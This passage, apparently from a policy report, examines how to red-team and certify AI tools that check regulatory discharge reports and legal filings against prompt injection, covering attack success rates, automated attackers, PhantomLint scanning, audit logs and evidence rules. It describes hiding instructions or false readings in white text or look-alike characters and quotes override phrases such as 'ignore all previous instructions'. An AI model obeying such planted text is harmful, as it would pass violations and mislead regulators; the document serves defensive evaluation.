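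Low figures like these have encouraged some optimism. After attackers failed in all 129 web browsing tests against Opus 5, The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 Google DeepMind study by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, gives reasons for caution. In the study, cooperating AI agents attacked seven models in 100 simulated tasks. The table shows the share of tasks in which the attackers succeeded against five of the models, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the weaker attacker and Gemini 4 Argon as the stronger one.

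| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 queries | Stronger attacker, 150 queries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

A certifier who used the weaker attacker and stopped at 150 queries would have found nothing wrong with Gemini 4 Argon. The Gemini figures are for the models alone, because Google switched off the separate filters that normally protect them.

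Kurakin and colleagues gave the attackers goals that were irrelevant to the user's task but mostly harmless, so that a model couldn't resist just by recognising danger. An attacker who wants a compliance tool to record a report as compliant is also asking for something that looks harmless, so a model that has learned to refuse theft or file deletion may still do it. But none of these 2026 tests used discharge reports or court filings, so they can't give a failure rate for a compliance tool.

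### What a red-team requirement would have to fix

The measured success rate of attacks on one model can be 0 or 34 per cent depending on the test conditions, so a rule that requires only "red-team testing" requires very little. The standard has to specify those conditions, several of which appear only as headings in the public pages of prEN 18282.

The discharge model needs two threat models, one for a factory that controls its whole report and one for a competitor that can only send a complaint with attachments. Testers who play the factory should leave the true reading where an inspector would see it. If a factory writes 24 where its meter showed 42, an inspector reading the report would be deceived too, and a more robust model would not help.

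How much the testers may know about the tool is a separate choice. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see a model's internal values, those who can see its confidence scores and those who see only its answers. In their tests, the success rate of attacks on a defence that runs the model twice and compares the results rose from 76 to 95 per cent when the attacker knew how the defence worked. A real factory sees only whether an inspector arrives, but the testers should get the tool's full answers and a description of its defences, because they have a few weeks to find weaknesses that a factory could look for over several years.

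The attack budget should run to thousands of queries, even though a factory files only twelve reports a year. A factory that guesses which commercial model the agency uses can rent the same model and practise in private. Practising on the wrong model can also help. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. The budget should also include working hours, since people do much of their thinking between queries. For the discharge model, an agency might set 200 hours and 10,000 queries.

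Those hours help little if the attackers lack skill. In the competition, a few people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with minor changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming, warns that crowdsourced attacks can be repetitive and add little coverage. A standard could require a team to prove its skill first by breaking a reference tool with known weaknesses within a day. The discharge team would also need someone who has written such reports, because a misleading explanation has to sound like something a plant operator would write.

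Testers also have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested models from 2025 and 2026 among others, 19.6 per cent of attack runs counted as successful when a language model graded them, but only 15.4 per cent did under a simpler automatic check. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can also fool automated judges, and they checked their own successes by hand. The discharge test can avoid most of this difficulty because the factory succeeds if the tool passes a report in which an inspector would see a breach, and a program can check that. The standard would still have to classify the cases in between, such as an error message or a summary that omits the reading.

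It should also state how often an attack has to work, because a model can respond differently to the same text. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

The stopping rule has to be in place before the test starts. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so no number of attempts was clearly enough. The discharge team could take 50 reports that show a breach and work on each until it gets a false pass or uses up that report's share of the budget. If the provider then repairs a weakness, the team should start again with a full budget. Otherwise the provider could block the exact wording the team found, and the retest would be a fixed test the provider had already seen.

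The published result should be the share of reports for which the team found at least one working attack, with a curve showing how that share grew with the number of queries. False passes and false flags again need separate figures. CAISI's average of 57 per cent covered tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program, and success rates varied widely among them. The working attacks should go only to the provider and the authorities. Dziemian and colleagues gave their full data to the British and American government institutes and published just 95 attacks, none of which worked on any closed model.

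### Automated attackers and what they miss

In an automated red team, a language model writes an attack, a program sends it to the tool, a judge scores the response, and the language model uses the score to write a better attack. The program can repeat this cycle all night, and a laboratory can rerun the program whenever the provider updates the tool.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared such a program with human experts on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With the same number of queries, the program found 47 confirmed weaknesses and the experts found 12. This comparison favours the program, because a query takes a machine very little effort, while an expert thinks hard before using one. The ratio might differ if both had equal time or money. The program also needed rules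 that forced it to vary its attacks, because it otherwise tended to settle on variants of one template.

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the human participants together succeeded every time on a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time. But the competition had more than 500 participants, far more than a certifier could normally hire. By November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues thought that human red-teaming might be close to its limit against some models, even though their automated attacker still succeeded. Their evidence about people is indirect, because it comes from attacks made in earlier competitions, which rarely work on recent Gemini models. People attacking those models afresh might find new attacks that work.

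OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, improves by practising against a model that is learning to resist it. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the attacker to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to injected instructions. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the most capable version of GPT-5.6 did little better than its predecessor. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against the new model and 20.8 per cent against the old one, according to figures Schneier on Security quoted from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. The model may have learned to resist the attacks GPT-Red tends to produce, which may differ from those people devised in the competitions. A provider that trains a compliance tool against an automated attacker should not be allowed to use the same attacker for the certification test.

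GPT-Red has also had less training with images and with attacks spread over several exchanges. Both matter for the discharge model because a factory can attach a scanned laboratory certificate, or use one month's report to set up a misleading explanation in the next. A program that only writes text also can't telephone the agency to ask which file formats its system accepts, as a factory's consultant might.

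Automated attacks can be expensive too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because of the cost. The adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that had done well against the fixed ones. The researchers had picked the 40 cases because they were vulnerable, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A certifier with a limited budget should choose its cases at random, before anyone knows which are vulnerable.

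It is sensible to require attacks by both a program and a small team of people. The program can cover many reports at several budgets, and the team can work on the attachments, the sequence of reports and anything else the program does not try.

### Grading the attacker's effort

ISO and IEC have taken up red-teaming as Part 7 of 42119, their series on testing AI systems. A general standard can describe how to organise a test, but whoever certifies compliance tools will still have to decide how much attacker effort a tool must withstand. Two older kinds of certification offer ways to express that level of effort.

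The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators rate the "attack potential" each attack requires by assigning points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to the product, and equipment the attacker needs. The total places the attack in a band, and a certified product has withstood attacks up to a stated band.

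Hiding a false reading in white type takes an afternoon, ordinary office software and no inside knowledge, so it would come at the bottom of such a scale. An attack that works only after experts have experimented for months on a copy of the agency's system would come near the top. The agency can then match the grade to what a false pass is worth to the company being checked. If treating its waste properly would cost a factory €200,000 a year, paying a consultant for several weeks to defeat the tool would be a good investment, so a tool that withstands only an afternoon's effort would be inadequate.

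The scale is an imperfect fit for text attacks because they are easy to copy. Smart card evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Repeating an attack on the discharge model may take no more than pasting in a paragraph, and a consultant who finds one that works can sell it to every factory in the region. A grade based on the effort of finding an attack would then overstate how well the agency is protected.

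Biometric testing offers a better model for the pass mark. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests in which people try to deceive fingerprint or face readers with fakes such as moulded fingers and masks. Testers report how often each kind of fake succeeds. The standard sets no limit on this rate, but the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies readers, sets a maximum for each kind.

Suppose a red team tries four kinds of attack on the discharge model in equal numbers: hidden instructions, hidden false readings, look-alike characters and misleading explanations. The model withstands all of them except the hidden false readings, which succeed 40 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 10 per cent, so the model would meet an overall limit of 15 per cent but fail if the same limit applied to each kind of attack. Separate limits make more sense, because a factory will use whichever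 method works.

### How much a pass is worth

Two teams can attack the same tool for the same number of hours and get different results. If a team finds nothing, the agency can't easily tell whether the tool was strong or the team was weak. A rival laboratory can't repeat the work exactly, because people learn as they go and have ideas at different times. Critics add that even a brilliant team can't show that no attack exists. Nasr and colleagues agree. They think evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defence, but can show at most that their attempt failed.

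Supporters reply that a graded certificate makes only a limited claim. It could state that a team with a given level of skill and access, using 200 hours and 10,000 queries, found a false pass for no more than 5 per cent of the reports. That statement remains true if somebody later breaks the tool with 2,000 hours of work. It is also more useful than a pass on a typo test, because the agency can compare the effort the attack took with what the factories it regulates stand to gain from a false pass.

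This reply addresses the claim that red-teaming proves too little, but not the differences between teams. The competition gives some reassurance about those differences, because the order of the models stayed largely stable throughout, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it. These findings support comparisons between tools more than they support any particular success rate.

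Having two teams work separately would help further, because the overlap between their findings suggests how much both have missed. If one team finds *a* weaknesses, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

total ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*.

If the teams find 12 and 10 weaknesses in the discharge model and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 15, and the teams have found 14 of them. If only 2 are the same, the estimated total is 60, and they have found 20. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and it assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A small overlap is therefore a clear warning that many weaknesses remain, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that the teams have found most of them.

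A grade also loses value as attacking models improve. With 150 queries per task, none of the three Gemini Flash models that Kurakin and colleagues used as attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon itself, used as the attacker, succeeded in 13 per cent of tasks. The factory can benefit from such an improvement without any more skill or patience by renting the newer model. A certificate should therefore state the attacking model as well as the number of hours and queries.

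## The case for safeguards in the procedure instead of a certificate for the model

Since a good red-team result can go out of date quickly, an agency might assume that some report will eventually mislead its tool, and arrange its procedure so that somebody catches the error before it does much harm. Companies handle the risk of a bookkeeper being deceived in the same way, by requiring a second signature and keeping receipts instead of trying to certify that it could never happen.

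On this view, no available test justifies trusting the model alone. Brazil's National Council of Justice leaned toward this view in its June 2026 note on hidden text, which proposed changes to procedure. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a more technical version, designed for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications.

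### Giving the model only what a person would see

The simplest protection against hidden text is to turn each page into an image, run character-recognition software on the image, and give the model only the text it extracts. White letters on a white background, hidden layers and words beyond the page's edge don't show up in the image, so they don't reach the model.

One drawback of the method is that character recognition can misread the 42 in a discharge report. It can also pick up text that people can't see. Murray found that a common recognition program could read barely off-white text on a white page, and had to blur low-contrast areas to prevent this.

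Bicakci's design instead filters the file's contents. A program checks the visible text, comments, metadata, hidden layers and revision history, and keeps only the readable text and section structure. It removes zero-width spaces and similar characters, and flags phrases that look like instructions. But Bicakci does not specify how the program decides what is visible, and the list of characters to remove omits look-alike letters, which Bicakci identifies as a threat.

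Cleaning can also remove important content. In a contract negotiation, the awkward clause may be in a tracked change or a comment. If a firm strips those out before its software reads the draft, the software could miss the clause, which would help the other side.

Cleaning also doesn't help against text in ordinary type. The Polish contractor Exdrog's explanation of its low bid ran to 280 pages, and probably no one would read an instruction in a footnote on page 180, even though it would be visible. Cleaning would not remove a misleading explanation of a high reading either.

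### Scanning for hidden text

Murray's program, PhantomLint, looks for hidden instructions by comparing the text in a file with the text visible on the page. It first checks each block of text for passages similar in meaning to ten stock phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "you must approve this". If it finds one, it makes an image of that part of the page and runs character recognition on it. It counts suspicious words as hidden if they are in the file but missing from the image, so the comparison works however the writer hid them.

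Murray made 26 test documents using nine ways of hiding text, including a font that displays every letter as a blank. PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all of them and in all 113 real documents that Murray collected. It raised no alarm on six documents whose instructions were visible. It raised three false alarms in 3,257 conference papers, a rate of 0.09 per cent. At that rate, an agency that received 12,000 reports a year could expect about 11 false alarms, though probably more if many reports were poor scans.

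PhantomLint's perfect detection score came from a test that favoured it. Murray found most of the real documents by searching for known phrases, some of them nearly identical to those on the program's list, and nobody tried to evade detection. The code is public, so a factory could reword a hidden instruction until PhantomLint stopped flagging it.

Hidden data is a more serious problem for compliance tools, and it was far more common than hidden instructions in the CV study. An invisible line giving a reading of 24 mg/l resembles none of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint would never check whether a person could see it. The agency could compare the file with the image for every block of text, but then any recognition error could cause a false alarm. For discharge reports, a sensible compromise would be to run the full comparison on every number and unit.

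### Keeping the file and a record of the run

An agency that keeps the original file can scan it again when better detectors appear. Lawyers found signs of hidden commands in the 11 decided Brazilian cases only because the files still existed. A record of what any AI system received and produced in those cases would help settle whether the commands changed the outcomes.

Running the tool again later is a poor substitute for such a record. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, point out that the same input can produce different outputs on different days, and that the version the police used may no longer be available. They also report that full records added to the workload of police and prosecutors when Hertfordshire police tried out a tool that drafts witness statements, because officers had to disclose every version of each transcript and statement.

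Bicakci's design uses hashes to make the record hard to falsify. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When an application arrives, the agency's software stores a hash of the original, cleans the text, stores a hash of the cleaned version and lists anything suspicious in a report.

The model then runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. Before the run, the processor calculates and signs a hash covering the model, the scoring criteria, the instructions and the software. An outside verifier compares this hash with that of the versions the agency committed to when it adopted the policy. After the run, the system signs and timestamps the hash and the model's output together, and stores them in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A human panel reads the output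 alongside the original application, makes the decision and records where it disagreed with the output.

An auditor could then confirm that the agency used the approved model and that nobody changed the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that this would not show that the score was right. If a hidden instruction survived the cleaning, the log would contain a valid record of a wrong result. The cleaning also takes place outside the protected environment, so the auditor has to trust the agency's log of that step. An agency that maintains its own list of approved versions also has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold the list.

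The design is a proposal, and Bicakci gives no measurements of its running cost or of how many attacks the cleaning would stop. It also depends on keeping the model and the scoring criteria secret, so that applicants can't tailor their text to them. A rejected applicant would get the model's written reasons and could ask an independent board to check the record on appeal, but this secrecy would make it hard to argue that the criteria were wrong.

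### Whether a human reviewer would notice

Most of these safeguards rely on a person to spot the model's errors, and that person can only spot errors in the documents they see. In the discharge example, inspectors visit the flagged factories, so they will discover a false flag, but nobody opens the reports that the model passed, so this check won't catch violations it missed.

The agency could have staff read a random share of the reports that the model passes. If they read 5 per cent, a factory that gets a false report past the model every month has a 46 per cent chance that someone will read at least one within a year, because 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. At 10 per cent, the chance is 72 per cent. These figures assume that the reader always notices the breach. If readers notice it only half the time, the 46 per cent falls to 26. They also have to read the report itself, since a summary by a misled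 model will probably leave out the breach.

Two British cases suggest that people can't be relied on to notice errors made by AI systems. In 2025 the authorities banned fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match, partly on the basis of inaccurate police intelligence. Calder and colleagues quote a letter in which the chief constable of West Midlands Police attributed one error, about a match against West Ham, to Microsoft's Copilot. The force had believed the information came from a Google search. A reviewer who doesn't know that a claim came from an AI system has no special reason to check it.

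In the other case, from the Hertfordshire trial, the tool added a description of a woman's height and hair to a statement although nobody had described her in the interview. An evaluation of the tool uncovered the addition. Calder and colleagues note that spotting such errors depends partly on what the people in the interview remember.

Both cases involved accidental errors. Deliberate ones may be harder to catch because an attacker can choose an error that looks plausible. A reviewer's success with ordinary AI mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a manipulated document. An agency could measure this directly by taking manipulated reports that had misled the model and slipping them into its reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers caught all of 60 such reports, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20 similar reports. It should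 also give the same reports to reviewers who can't see the model's answer, to find out whether seeing it makes people less careful.

Notice and appeal bring in someone with a stronger motive to look for errors. A factory that learns an AI system helped flag it can point out a mistake, but one that the model wrongly passed will not report the error. This is less of a problem for court filings, because an opponent reads them. In Ibirité, the bank's lawyers found the hidden text. An environmental agency has no such opponent, but it could publish the reports with the model's verdicts so that neighbours and competitors could object.

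### Keeping the tool out of some decisions

If neither tests nor reviewers are reliable enough, the remaining option is to bar the tool from certain decisions. The mildest version forbids using the tool to decide alone, and Bicakci describes this as the emerging consensus in research on grant evaluation. A stricter version would exclude AI from any decision where nobody reads the original document afterwards or where the harm is hard to undo. Connecticut's state courts don't use AI on filings, so there was no court AI system for a litigant's hidden commands to mislead in 2026. Calder and colleagues urge developers and users to ask why officials can't see the information in its raw form, though they don't call for a ban.

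If an agency bans the model, people have to read the reports themselves or the reports go unread. In the earlier example, hidden text cut the number of breaches the model caught from 48 to 24 out of 50. If the agency banned the model and had time to read only 100 of the 1,000 reports, chosen at random, it would find about five breaches. Even a tool that attackers can mislead may therefore be better than none for choosing which reports to read. The case for a ban is much stronger for the decision to impose a fine, because there are fewer documents to read and the person who loses has a right to a reasoned judgment.

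The subcommittee that drafted Ontario's proposals on AI-generated evidence in civil cases considered restricting such evidence but thought this neither viable nor preferable, according to one of its members in Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The proposals would instead require parties to disclose which AI system they used, how its developer trained it and what prompts they gave it.

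### Courts as gatekeepers

A court can also decide case by case whether to admit an AI tool's output as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, it is based on enough facts or data, the expert's methods are reliable, and the expert applied them properly to the case.

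The rule sets no maximum error rate. Under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision on scientific evidence, judges may consider a method's known or potential error rate, but they decide how much error is too much.

Suppose the environmental agency accuses a factory of inventing its readings, and its evidence is an AI analysis of twelve monthly reports. If a statistician relies on the analysis in court, Rule 702 applies. If an inspector who only ran the tool presents the printout, it is unclear whether the rule applies (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). At present, such output usually has to pass only the tests of relevance and authenticity, without a hearing on its reliability (National Law Review, *Ai Forensic Tools*, 2026).

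The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the four requirements to AI output offered without an expert. Under the May 2026 version, the party offering the output would ordinarily still have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note's example of such proof is convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate, again without a number.

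The note also lists matters for the judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system. Asking about records would help the judge detect a litigant who runs a chatbot ten times and files the best answer.

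Neither the draft rule nor the note mentions deliberate manipulation of the system's inputs. A judge could still consider it under the requirement of similar circumstances, because a study of honest reports does not closely match a case in which whoever wrote the reports had a reason to mislead the tool. For an accusation of fraud, the judge would also need to know how often the tool flags honest factories as fraudulent.

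The US Department of Justice objected to the published version because it thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, according to National Law Review, and others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would admit more unreliable testimony. In response to those who wanted to wait, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

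### Where Rule 707 stands in late 2026

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafts proposals, and the Standing Committee above it decides which go forward. The Standing Committee approved the first version of the rule for public comment in June 2025.

On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to recommend action on Rule 707. It revised the draft, agreed that the new version would need another round of public comment if it went ahead, and chose to consult technology experts first. National Law Review attributes the decision to the Standing Committee's June meeting, but the U.S. Courts (2026) report on that meeting lists the rule only for information, as still under consideration by the advisory committee.

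Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) recounts that the experts who met the advisory committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the output of ordinary software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the committee revives the rule, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

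### Police work and the British presumption about computers

In 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the use of software-generated evidence in criminal proceedings, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office scandal had shown the danger of this presumption, because faulty figures from the Horizon accounting system had helped to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices and had no way of examining the software.

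The presumption that a computer was working properly suits compliance tools badly. A language model that follows a hidden instruction has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so a court could correctly find that the computer was working and still accept a manipulated result. A defendant would need to know about the manipulation to challenge it, and the evidence may be in a file that only the police hold.

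Calder and colleagues examined how language models could affect criminal cases in England and Wales. They identified 15 police tasks that the models could perform, from summarising intelligence to drafting the report that informs a charging decision. They also identified 17 risks and illustrated them with 42 examples. A detail invented by a model may strengthen a weak case enough for prosecutors to bring charges, or it may discredit an honest witness when the defence discovers it.

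Prompt attacks are one of the 17 risks, and the examples given are of attacks by people who use the tool, such as someone who gets round its fixed instructions to stop it redacting certain information. Access controls on the tool would not stop an outsider, such as a suspect or complainant, who plants instructions in a document.

Courts may struggle to act as gatekeepers because there is no agreement on how to test language models for police work, and it may be hard to find an expert witness who understands a tool and can explain it to a court. A rule like 707, which ordinarily requires an expert, could in practice exclude most AI evidence until such experts are available.

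### Untested safeguards, and cases no court examines

Procedural safeguards can fail too, and an agency that has never tested its reviewers or its text cleaning has no better grounds for trusting them than for trusting an untested model. Courts also see few of the decisions that matter. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73 per cent of cases in magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. In those cases no trial examines the evidence, but an AI-written case summary may still influence the sentence. Many administrative penalties are small enough that paying is cheaper than appealing. When the model wrongly passes a report, no proceedings follow.

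This is a strong argument against relying on courts, and it favours some check before the tool is used. It is weaker against the other safeguards, because cleaning, scanning, record-keeping and random sampling can cover uncontested reports as well as disputed ones without anyone having to sue.

A red-team evaluation can also test the safeguards together with the model. The testers would submit manipulated reports to the whole procedure, including the reviewers, and count the wrong final decisions. Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the results would not be enough. Suppose the scanner misses 10 per cent of hidden instructions, the model follows 30 per cent of those it receives, and reviewers miss half of the resulting errors. Only 1.5 per cent of these attacks would succeed. But the scanner does not detect a misleading explanation in visible text. If the model accepts 30 per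 cent of such explanations and reviewers accept 80 per cent of those, 24 per cent of the attacks succeed, so a factory will choose that method.

The result would hold only for the procedure as tested. If an agency later saved money by reading 5 per cent of the passed reports instead of 10, it would have changed the system, just as it would by replacing the model.

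## Which changes to a legal text should leave the decision unchanged

A tester who alters a document has to know whether the right answer has changed too. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a new output is an error or a correct response to the altered document. A meaning-preserving change is one that should not alter the text's legal effect. The five views disagree on whether anyone can identify such changes in advance.

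One character can decide a case. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), a US appeals court considered whether delivery drivers in Maine were entitled to overtime pay. State law exempted several kinds of work with perishable food, and the list ended with "packing for shipment or distribution". A comma after "shipment" would have made distribution itself exempt, and the drivers would have lost. Without the comma, the phrase could be read as covering only packing, which the drivers didn't do. The lower court had ruled for the dairy, but the appeals court found the wording ambiguous and ruled for the drivers. A typo test that added or dropped commas at random would penalise a tool for changing its decision when this comma was added.

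### One character in a discharge report

If a factory's report misspells "suspended solids" as "suspened solids", the finding should stay the same. But if the limit in the factory's permit changes from 30 to 3.0 mg/l, a factory that discharged 22 mg/l goes from compliance to breach. A factory that discharged 42 mg/l is in breach under either limit, so the same edit shouldn't change its finding. If the 3.0 appears only where the factory quotes the limit in its own report, neither finding should change, because a factory can't alter its permit by misquoting it.

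Misspelled chemical names aren't always harmless. "Nitrate" and "nitrite" differ by one letter but are different substances, and a permit may set a separate limit for each. Similarly, 1.500 normally means fifteen hundred in a German report but one and a half in a British one. A program that looks only at characters therefore can't tell harmless edits from harmful ones. Someone has to consider the rule, the facts and the legal status of the document.

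If *x* is the original document, *τ*(*x*) the altered one and *f* the tool, a meaning-preserving change requires

*f*(*τ*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

A change that alters the right answer requires

*f*(*τ*(*x*)) = *y*,

where *y* is the right answer for the altered document. The first condition is easier to test. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a report shows a breach and still agree that a missing "d" has nothing to do with it. For the second, the tester has to know the right answer after the change.

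### Ignoring too much

A model can fail by changing its answer when it shouldn't, or by keeping its answer when it should change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that protecting a model against the first failure can make the second more common. They studied models that read handwritten digits. One had a proven guarantee that, for 87 per cent of the test images, it would label the digit correctly and keep that label after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's value.

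They then altered images within that limit, trying to make human labellers see a different digit. The model agreed with the labellers on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program and on 12 per cent of those the researchers altered by hand, which is no better than chance. The guarantee still held, because the model kept its original answer even when people saw a different digit.

A guarantee based on edit distance has the same defect wherever one character can change the correct decision. A report of 42 mg/l is one edit away from a report of 4.2 mg/l. If the discharge tool correctly flags the first and guarantees that answer against any single edit to the text, it must also flag the second, even though the second factory is well within the limit.

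A better measure of distance would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a measure that always places inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different ones as it is to build a model that is always right. Anyone who had such a measure could decide a new case by copying the answer from the nearest decided one. A standard therefore cannot use a general formula for the "size" of a legal change in place of a judgement about the particular rule.

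The experiments used small images, so they don't show how large the problem is for language models. The trade-off arises when developers train a model to resist every change below a certain size, including changes that should alter the decision. It isn't inevitable, since a model that read every report correctly would make neither kind of error.

Also in 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed a way to test language models for the second failure. They had experts make small edits to examples from ten existing test collections, usually changing the right answer, and called the edited examples contrast sets. Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on these than on the original tests.

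A standard could combine the two kinds of edit. Suppose a tester makes two new versions of each of 200 discharge reports, one with a misspelled word and one with a moved decimal point that reverses the finding. Two tools answer correctly on all the originals. The first tool never changes its answer, so it gets every decimal version wrong. The second changes its answer on six of the misspelled versions and gets six of the decimal versions wrong. On misspellings alone, the first tool looks better because its flip rate is zero and the second's is 3 per cent. But if a report counts only when the tool gets all three versions right, the first tool scores zero and the second scores at least 94 per cent.

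### LexGuard and Chinese criminal law

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on legal material. They wrote 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases under Chinese law. Each pair has an original and an altered version, with the provisions that apply to each. In one bribery case, the alteration adds an intermediary, a benefit sought in return and a voluntary surrender. The surrender brings in Article 67, which allows a lighter sentence. The model has to name the provisions that apply after the change.

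To make changes that should not affect the decision, researchers appended hostile text to real cases from two collections of Chinese judgments. The text contained citations of invented authorities, demands for a particular verdict, instructions for the model to take on another role, or an imitation of the format of an answer.

They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its own with LexGuard, a system they built around the same model. LexGuard works in four steps:

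1. Language models translate statutes into logical rules in advance. Each rule states the conditions under which a provision applies and the range of penalties that follows. Automatic checks look for contradictions and try the rules on known cases.
2. Two copies of the model read the case, one as prosecutor and one as defence lawyer. Each extracts facts and proposes provisions.
3. The model matches the extracted facts to the conditions in the rules, such as intent, amount or harm.
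4. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, rejects any provision whose conditions the facts don't meet. If the two sides' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the system goes back to the text.

Details such as the defendant's wealth don't appear in the rules, so they can't affect the solver's result directly. The rule for the discharge limit would be that a suspended solids reading above 30 mg/l is a breach. Once the system has extracted the substance and the number, a misspelling elsewhere has no effect, but a moved decimal point changes the number and may change the result.

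| Result | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right provisions after a relevant change | 69.1% | 77.0% |
| Same answer before and after hostile text | 5.7% | 26.0% |
| Right both before and after hostile text | 0.8% | 15.7% |
| Share of initially right answers that hostile text made wrong | 56.3% | 49.9% |

On these figures, GPT-5.2 responded to relevant changes far more reliably than it ignored irrelevant ones. Prompting it to reason through the legal elements, or showing it worked examples, made little difference to either. LexGuard did better on both, so it didn't gain stability by ignoring relevant facts. It also distinguished similar offences better, choosing exactly the right provisions in 88.7 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 58.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone.

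The results on hostile text deserve little weight. A breakdown by type of attack puts LexGuard's accuracy after an attack at between 2.6 and 5.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 15.7 per cent in the table. Each success rate in that breakdown rests on only about two to four cases that the system had answered correctly before the attack. One reason for the low numbers may be that the real cases involve four or five provisions on average, so a single omission can make the whole answer wrong. Chen and colleagues also do not report how often the answer changes when the model reads the same case twice without hostile text.

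The two categories do not separate the changes cleanly. In the breakdown for altered facts, the right answer changed in 42 per cent of the instances classed as changes of expression and 55 per cent of those classed as noise, probably because one altered case can combine several edits, as the bribery case does. A certifier should change one thing at a time so that it can tell which edit changed the decision. Only 18 instances involve changes in amounts, which are the closest to a changed discharge reading, and the system returned an answer for about 14 of them.

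LexGuard's own worked example shows that a solver can't correct wrong facts. According to the case text, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine, and he confessed after the police arrested him. He had earlier spent time in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. The two copies of the model turned the arrest into a voluntary surrender and the detentions into previous convictions. The solver then applied valid logic to these wrong facts and confirmed that the provisions on surrender and on repeat offenders both applied. If a factory got the discharge tool to extract a hidden reading of 24 mg/l, the resulting finding of compliance would be just as logical.

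*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that translation is the weak step. Five language models translated clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic, and a solver decided whether a given statement followed. Accuracy ranged from 42 to 75 per cent. All five models did better when they judged the translated logic themselves, but they often reached conclusions that the logic didn't support.

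### An opinion added to the facts

In an earlier study, *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked them to choose the right charge from four similar ones. They then added a single irrelevant sentence, which said that somebody thought the defendant had committed one of the other offences. This changed neither the facts nor the law, so the models' answers should not have changed. The table shows accuracy on 3,323 cases, broken down by who was said to hold the opinion.

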